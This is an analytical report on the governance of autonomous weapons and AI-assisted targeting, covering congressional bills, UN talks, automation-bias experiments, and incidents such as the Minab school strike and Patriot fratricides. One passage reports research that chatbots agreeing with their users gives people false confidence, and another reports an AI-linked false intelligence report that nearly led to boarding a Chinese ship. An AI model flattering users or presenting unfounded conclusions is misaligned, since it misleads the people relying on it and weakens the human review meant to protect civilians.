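The main attraction of putting the rules into the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill, is that only Congress could then change them, while the Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, five days after the president signed the memorandum, by 18 votes to 9 according to Breaking Defense (2026).

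Most of the committee's text on autonomy came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The text also drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly that used the phrase "ultimate human responsibility." *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the phrase as an attempt to keep lethal force under human authority. But the text also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

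The committee kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and the directive's review process, and would have written both into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it also specified what the standard requires. Human operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon must have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, send operators enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

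The supervision clause could go further than the 2023 directive, which already promises that people will be able to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways but also allows autonomous weapons without operator supervision. If every weapon had to allow a person to intervene throughout its attack, a human would have to be at least on the loop. A drone that keeps hunting after jamming has cut its link would not meet that requirement. The Pentagon could reply that the drone allowed for supervision until the enemy interfered. The clause's effect would depend on which reading officials or courts adopted.

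If the truck drone hit a bakery van, the records would also help investigators find out whether the classifier had mistaken the van for a military truck or an operator had drawn the search area badly. At present, outsiders usually can't tell these errors apart, and neither can the next unit to use the drone unless somebody tells them what went wrong.

The committee also included a clause that would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The clause would still allow the use of AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

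The House Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill's technology provisions also includes a central repository, but it would list test ranges and other facilities where developers could try out their weapons, rather than collect reports of accidents. The House also proposed regional test centres and better monitoring of weapons for cyber attacks. These measures would make good testing easier, but unlike the Senate clauses, they set no requirements for what an operator must be able to do.

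The Senate committee's text then stalled. On July 14 the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to move ahead with the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own bill, but the Senate still had only the committee's version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). That month the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

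On December 8 both chambers released new texts, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reports that they had not resolved all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps the repository of test facilities and the regional test centres. Its procurement and research sections also cover specific uses of autonomy, including uncrewed surface vessels and defences against small drones. No heading in those sections matches the Senate committee's general rules for autonomous weapons, its incident repository or its ban on AI launch decisions.

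Negotiators may not have dropped the clauses. Defence bills usually cover general policy and nuclear forces in later parts, so anyone relying on the clauses would need to check those parts first. On December 8 the committee's rules were still proposals, and this bill had not yet made the nuclear ban law.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its bill would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed such a command, officials had already set deadlines for it. The new command may therefore take shape before anyone outside the Pentagon knows which version of the rules it will follow.

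### British and NATO standards

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain considers weapons without it unacceptable. This is firmer than the American wording because Britain says it won't use such weapons. In practice the two standards may be similar, since "context-appropriate" can be interpreted about as broadly as the American term "appropriate".

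NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021. They call for clear human responsibility, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to AI in general, including decision-support software, most of which the Pentagon's directive doesn't cover. But they don't create a common approval process. Each member still decides which weapons to field, so American, British and Polish units fighting side by side could have different rules for the same drone.

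### The decision in Geneva

International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to spend two years developing rules.

Governments have left open whether the rules will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but got a mandate to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 instead. Countries can propose binding or optional rules until then, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

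Activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language, and ABC News reports that both want more freedom to develop such weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted result to opposition from these and other big arms producers. China's position has been less clear. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. But it described them so narrowly, in part as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that the ban would probably not cover most of the drones now in development.

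Supporters of a treaty had hoped for more. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In August the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross committee, wanted them to be legally binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, considered it a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it less favourably.

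The convention has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Most countries at the talks supported work towards a treaty, so without the consensus rule the seven countries might well have got the negotiations they wanted. The rule will also apply to any text the talks produce by 2028.

### A ban, binding limits or existing law

The moral case for a treaty ban is that no machine should decide to kill a person. Human Rights Watch has argued since 2012 that governments should prohibit fully autonomous weapons before they spread. Better software wouldn't remove this objection, because even a machine that never hit the wrong person would kill without understanding what it was doing. The practical case is that weaker rules will erode, because a limit is easier to stretch than a flat ban. A commander whose drones keep losing their signal will always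 have a reason to let them search a little longer and a little further.

Supporters of a ban can also cite as a precedent the same convention's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which members adopted before any army had used such lasers widely. Activists quoted by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, so there may still be time for another early ban.

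Opponents reply that blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had little use for them. Autonomous drones are far more valuable, especially to a country that is short of soldiers and faces heavy jamming. Military need can lead countries to abandon treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

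A ban would also be hard to draft and verify. If it used the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, it would cover Patriot batteries in automatic mode and the guns that protect warships from missiles. A treaty that exempted those, and perhaps the Harpy over an empty desert, would start to look like a set of limits rather than a ban. Inspection would be difficult because a change of settings or orders can make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous. Supporters answer that a ban can work without perfect inspection, by making companies reluctant to sell a weapon and officers reluctant to admit using it. That happened to some extent with landmines, even in countries that never joined the treaty banning them.

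The Red Cross wants states to adopt binding rules banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of the attack. The Red Cross argues that the law of war already requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they can do so only if they know roughly what the weapon will encounter.

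In the case of the scattered tank formation, a treaty with tight limits on time and area would have required the brigade's drones to turn back or request a new decision once the tanks had dispersed. Whether they could continue under the current directive depends on what the brigade intended and what the drones were approved to do.

The usual objection is that no single set of numbers suits every battlefield, since nine minutes above a market could be disastrous even though nine hours over an empty sea may endanger nobody. Diplomats would probably avoid the problem by choosing general words, perhaps ones as vague as "appropriate". Another objection is that only careful countries would sign, which would put them at a disadvantage.

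The objection about numbers is weaker than it sounds, at least when the United States makes it. The Pentagon already requires its weapons to complete attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, so it accepts that such limits make sense. A treaty would take away its freedom to set those limits alone. The United States may have good reasons to keep that freedom, but they concern sovereignty and trust in rivals more than how the weapons work. The objection about careless countries is stronger, and no treaty wording can remove it.

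Those who favor relying on existing law argue that it already contains the important rules. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions. These duties apply to people whatever weapon they use, bind even states that would never sign a new treaty, and need no revision when the technology changes. If automation makes attacks more accurate, as the 2018 US paper argues, a new prohibition might force armies to keep using weapons that kill more civilians.

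Existing law requires people to make these judgments but doesn't specify how much of the work they may leave to a machine. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the same swarm was lawful. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so their disagreement might only come out after people had died. A prosecutor would then have difficulty finding anyone to hold responsible, as Human Rights Watch described.

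Binding limits seem the best of the three options on their merits. They deal with the gap in existing law without requiring navies to switch off their missile defences. But the countries whose weapons matter most can veto them in Geneva. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus process, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though neither the United States nor Russia has joined either of those treaties. If the talks produce only optional rules by 2028, the seven countries that asked for negotiations will have to choose between a weak text that includes both powers and a stronger one that probably includes neither.

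## How well people check targets that software proposes

Armed forces already depend on officers to approve targets that software has proposed. One way to judge how much protection this gives is to measure what share of the software's errors the officers catch.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Even with a human in the loop for every attack, 80 wrong targets get through if reviewers catch 20 per cent of the errors, and 20 get through if they catch 80 per cent.

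Reviewing 1,000 targets takes about 5.6 hours of work at 20 seconds each, or about 167 hours at ten minutes each. A US Army team of 20 used Maven Smart System to do the work of 2,000 people. If they did nothing else during an eight-hour shift, 20 people could spend just under ten minutes of staff time on each target, compared with 16 hours for 2,000 people.

More time and more reviewers help only if they bring new information. Suppose a list of proposed targets contains 100 errors and each of two reviewers catches 80 per cent of them. If they work from separate evidence, the first misses 20 errors and the second catches all but four of those. If both check the targets against the same old database, the second may miss the same 20 errors as the first.

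Commanders need to know how many valid targets their reviewers reject, as well as the share of errors they catch, because an officer who rejected every target would catch every error.

### Two ways to trust a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss problems it does not flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert.

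An officer who accepts a false label despite evidence against it makes an error of commission. For example, software labels a bakery van as a rocket carrier, and the officer reads the label, glances at a photograph in which the baker's sign is legible, and approves the strike. An officer can also miss something the software did not report, which is an error of omission. The software may correctly list a warehouse as an arms depot but have no data on the families who moved into it last week, so the officer sees no warning about civilians and concludes that there are none. This kind of error is harder to prevent because nothing on the screen is false.

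The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a computer's advice when they should take it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgment.

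Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. That makes sense, since few people keep looking hard for mistakes they almost never find. In the example of 1,000 targets, if engineers cut the software's error rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but reviewers relax and catch 20 per cent of the errors instead of 80 per cent, the number of wrong targets that get through falls only from 20 to 16, even though the software makes a fifth as many errors.

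### Experiments on identifying targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to view an aircraft that had some of its features hidden.

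In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

How often people deferred to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners tend to distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot come closest to trusting it the right amount.

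The study is better evidence about who defers to AI than about who makes mistakes because of it, because the curve combines responses to good and bad advice, and switching is the right choice when the advice is right. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds. Both results suggest that analysts will rely on software most when the picture is unclear and they doubt themselves, which is when they are least able to check it.

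In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of switching to it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3) for the comparison group. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

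This is good news for armies, since it suggests that future officers can learn when to trust a system. However, the cadets took the test three years after the public did, knew more about AI and were better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for knowledge and skill, but they acknowledge that they can't show that training at West Point caused it.

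Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. However, the comparison includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as there were easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the true rate at which people rejected correct advice is much lower.

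Cadets would probably catch fewer than 92 per cent of the errors on a real target list. In the experiment, they had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they could check the aircraft against a guide. The advice was wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. An officer working through a target list usually sees the software's answer first, seldom meets an error and may have no separate evidence to consult. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

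Newer research on language models is worrying, though it doesn't involve military tasks. Defense One (2026) describes a January study by researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people who used these models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence. An officer who asks a chatbot whether a truck is carrying rockets might therefore become more confident in a hunch without gaining any new evidence.

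### Lavender

The best-known dispute over human review concerns Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the magazine's claim that, early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. One officer told the magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

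If that is accurate, the review would have caught very few errors. Checking that a target is male would catch the error if Lavender had wrongly flagged a woman as a militant, but not if it had flagged a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack is lawful and meets the army's own rules.

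Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that its commanders were willing to accept.

Both sides agree that the army had a database called Lavender and used it in intelligence work on suspected militants. They disagree about how long officers spent on each name and how thoroughly they checked it, and no outsider has been able to audit the records. The 10 per cent error rate also comes from the magazine's sources and has not been independently confirmed.

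Kahn and colleagues' explanation would move the important decision to an earlier stage, but would not clear the army of blame. Before the review starts, a commander decides what score puts someone on the list. Lowering that score makes the list both longer and less accurate. If a strict threshold yields 5,000 names, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and a loose one yields 20,000, of which 15 per cent are wrong, loosening the threshold raises the number of errors from 250 to 3,000. Reviewers then have four times as many names to check and twelve times as many mistakes to find.

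### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reports in July said 168 pupils were killed, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), published in September, gives the number as 123 children. Hindustan Times' *The Minab School Strike* reproduces a frame from a video that experts told Reuters appears to show an American Tomahawk missile hitting near the school.

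The leading explanation is that the United States used old information. Military Times relays a CNN report that US Central Command created the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. CNN's sources had been briefed on the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that Maven Smart System helped them reach.

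If the database still listed the building as a military site, even a careful reviewer could have approved it as a target, because the proposal would have matched the database. However long the reviewer spent on the same records, finding the mistake would have required other evidence, such as a recent satellite picture or a phone call to someone who knew Minab.

Later reports place more blame on the people involved. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the military missed a note that identified the site as a school. Σγούρδου (2026), in *Το φονικό «λάθος» στη Μινάμπ με τις 168 νεκρές μαθήτριες* on HuffPost's Greek site, cites a July CNN report that military personnel had ignored warnings in the database about old information. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, says senior commanders decided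 to bypass the warnings and adds that the Pentagon had cut the team responsible for protecting civilians. The Pentagon and Central Command declined to comment because their investigation was still under way.

If those reports are right, Minab is a poor example of automation bias, because commanders who override a warning aren't trusting the software too much. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had already reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. But blaming only people or only AI is too simple, because people failed to update a record and seem to have disregarded warnings, while software helped them attack so many places in one day that each could receive little attention.

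By July 1 the Pentagon had not released its investigation of the strike, and key facts were still in dispute, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab* (2026). In September the magazine reported that, according to the investigation, outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike. That would make AI's role an official finding, but it would not establish how large that role was or whether an officer checked this particular building.

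Bloomberg reported in late September that the military had changed its AI targeting after the strike. According to Keating, Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. How much this helps depends on what Maven checks the intelligence against. A new satellite image could show a playground where the old record lists a barracks, but rereading the same record would lead to the same conclusion.

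### A Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated through the US military that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false because an analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

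The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources familiar with the incident. They said military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. One called the report "entirely false", and one believed the incident "almost started a war". The last claim is an opinion about what China would have done, so it deserves less weight than the account of the aircraft.

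Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but he also notes that CNN's story does not reveal exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst may have asked a chatbot what the cargo was and believed a hallucination, or may have misread the cargo list and used AI only to write up the mistake. In the second case, the software would have made a human error look more convincing but would not have caused it.

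Either way, the error entered the process long before anyone had to approve an operation. The officers who planned the boarding had a finished report, probably with little sign of how the analyst had produced it. They were checking whether boarding the ship was a sensible response to nuclear cargo, and it may well have been. Somebody caught the mistake in time, but only after many people had handled the report.

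### Mistakes without AI

People made these mistakes long before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers don't ask where their data came from or tell anyone how uncertain it is. Schneider thinks AI makes these mistakes easier to make, because it makes people more confident in an assessment and less able to see what it is based on.

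The closest precedent for Minab involved no AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had placed it at the wrong address. The databases they checked for sites to avoid still listed the embassy at its old location. Several people had reviewed the target, but their checks all failed because nobody had updated the records.

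Good software could have prevented that. A program can compare every target on a list with this morning's satellite images, a register of schools and the latest no-strike list, and can repeat the comparison every hour without getting tired. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that in a perfect world, software would handle more of the technical detail and people would spend more of their time on larger choices, such as how to comply with the law of war.

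An army that saves time on each target can spend it on checking or on finding more targets. Suppose analysts working by hand propose 100 targets in a day and 15 per cent are wrong. With software they propose 1,000, and only 5 per cent are wrong. The error rate falls by two thirds, but the number of wrong targets rises from 15 to 50. The extra strikes might end the war sooner and save lives overall, but that is a claim about strategy that a low error rate doesn't support.

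A fair comparison has to count total harm as well as the error rate. By that standard, AI is most clearly useful for removing targets from a list, for instance by finding a school where the database shows a barracks. If it wrongly flags a real barracks as a school, the army is delayed, whereas wrongly adding a target can kill civilians.

### How to make review work

Reviewers can check a recommendation more thoroughly if the screen shows its sources. For a building, those would be the latest image, its date, and the name of whoever last confirmed the building's use. A long explanation from the software is a poor substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that designs work best when they lead people to verify the output themselves, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

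The reports about Minab suggest that showing people a warning isn't enough. If the database did show commanders a warning that its information was old, they overlooked it or chose to go ahead. A stricter design would block approval of a fixed target until somebody had found evidence from, say, the past month, or until a named senior officer had accepted the risk in writing. This would slow the work down, and the delay would prevent some strikes.

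Armies could also require reviewers to record their reasons, including which evidence, apart from the software's recommendation, shows that the target is military. An officer who can't name any has found a problem before the strike, and investigators can examine the written reasons afterwards. Tired reviewers will copy and paste, though supervisors could spot some of this by looking for approvals with identical wording. The experiments with aircraft didn't test written reasons, so the case for them rests more on common sense than on measurement.

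Commanders could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known false targets among the software's proposals. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. An army could mix 50 false targets into a list of 1,000. If reviewers rejected 40 of them, their catch rate would be about 80 per cent, although with a sample that small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 67 and 89 per cent. Results from several weeks would narrow the range. The planted targets would also keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often than they would from the software's proposals alone.

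Planting false targets to test reviewers raises problems of safety and realism. A planted target that a reviewer approves must never reach a weapon, so the system would have to remove it automatically, and engineers would have to test that step as thoroughly as any other part of the weapon. Reviewers might also learn to spot crude fakes, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, while still missing the errors that matter. The best test material would be real past mistakes, including cases where the database was out of date and only a fresh image revealed the error. Even so, not wanting to know the result is a poor reason for an army to avoid the test, and a commander who has never measured how often reviewers catch false targets can't honestly promise that human approval protects civilians.

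Training should help as well, if it accounts for even part of the difference between the cadets and the public. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend combining training with better design and procedures, based on case studies of Tesla's driver assistance, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences, including the Patriot. But training can't give a reviewer more time or newer data, and it depends on having people to train. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder. By 2017, he could barely find people to do the job.

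Limiting the number of targets is the most direct remedy and the least popular with commanders. An army would decide how long a proper check takes, count its qualified reviewers and approve no more targets than they can handle. With 20 reviewers and ten minutes per target, the limit would be 960 targets in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check took an hour, it would be 160. To approve more, the army would have to pay for more reviewers instead of rushing the checks and killing more civilians as a result.

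Critics of such a limit can reasonably object that some targets will disappear before anyone reviews them. A rocket launcher that comes out from under the trees may be gone in five minutes, and the people it fires on could die while the target awaits review. That is a good reason to reserve some reviewers for urgent cases, but it doesn't apply to a building that has been in the same place for years. The United States and Israel also chose the day their war with Iran began, so reviewers could have checked fixed targets such as the one in Minab in the weeks before. A limit makes least sense for air defence, where the attacker decides how many missiles arrive and how quickly.

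## How well people can stop a system that acts on its own

A person on the loop controls a weapon by stopping it. To do that, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act before the weapon fires. If there isn't enough time for those steps, the supervisor can't stop the weapon from firing, despite having the authority to.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 700 metres a second and the ship's radar first detects it at 25 kilometres. It will arrive in about 36 seconds. Say the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a steady track, and the ship has to fire at least 15 seconds before impact to leave time for a second shot. That leaves the crew about 16 seconds to decide and act. A supervisor who takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to work out what the object is and 2 to act would have about 3 seconds to spare. If the missile flies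 so low that the radar first detects it at 15 kilometres, the crew has only one or two seconds.

The supervisor of an automatic weapon has even less time than this, because they must act before the weapon fires, not before the missile arrives. If the software fires as soon as it has a track, the supervisor can't prevent the shot, even though the missile is still half a minute away. Designers could make the software wait a few seconds, but the ship would then lose some of its chances to shoot. Operators can stop some weapons after launch. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*), but nobody can call back shells from a gun.

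A supervisor can also run out of attention when many targets arrive together. If a weapon makes 12 engagements a minute and each needs 8 seconds of attention, one supervisor has 96 seconds of work in every minute. Working without a break, the supervisor can review seven or eight of them. The other four or five go ahead unexamined, which adds up to more than 20 in five minutes. If each engagement required human approval, those targets would have to wait, and some of the missiles might hit the ship. A second supervisor would cut the load to 48 seconds a minute each, but both would still be overloaded if six missiles arrived within the same ten seconds.

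### Why air defences have automatic modes

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, shows why navies accept this. The U.S. Navy's official description, *MK 15*, says the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the gun's range at a couple of miles and the missiles' speed at half a mile to a mile a second, so a missile crosses that range in roughly two to four seconds.

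Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot act on their own under defined conditions, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that operators normally control Phalanx directly and switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can handle. Aegis, which controls a warship's longer-range defences, has several modes with different degrees of authority to fire.

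Crews can set those conditions by area, time and target type. For example, a ship's crew might allow automatic fire only in the sector facing the enemy, only during an attack, and only against objects flying fast towards the ship. The system would then not fire on an airliner crossing another sector at a steady height. The crew can make these choices calmly, before anything is in the air. But the software infers an object's type from features such as speed and course, so a friendly aircraft that flies like a missile may still meet the conditions.

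Patriot had this problem from the start. One of its engineers told Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on the system since the late 1970s, that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated almost any risk. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where one object is much easier to mistake for another.

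When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it anyway in the Gulf War of 1991, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each engagement. The Army came out of the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers, but could not persuade the people developing Patriot and its training.

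### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend when an American Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage.

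Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its descent. The system's criteria for such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the British investigators thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about and could not answer the encrypted query. Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about other aircraft in the area.

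If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They had a minute, which was plenty of time to stop the shot, but almost no evidence that they should.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. The British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, so their figure seems more reliable, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. It is also unclear how far the software controlled the launch. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's later account implies that the system was in automatic mode. If a person did decide to fire, this was automation bias with a human in the loop rather than a failure to veto an automatic launch.

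### The F/A-18

On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to US Central Command's summary of its inquiry, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

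Hawley describes the order differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so crews left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries said, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

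If Hawley is right, the precaution that commanders added after the first accident helped cause the second, because it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. The officer could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

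### Rare mistakes and real missiles

The Army had sent Patriot to defend against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. But American units had only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

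The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days. If a system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real attacks, so nearly a third of its alerts would be wrong. In the massive Soviet attack that Safeguard's designers had in mind, with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same error rate would make very few alerts wrong. How far a crew should trust an alert therefore depends on what else is flying as well as on the system's accuracy.

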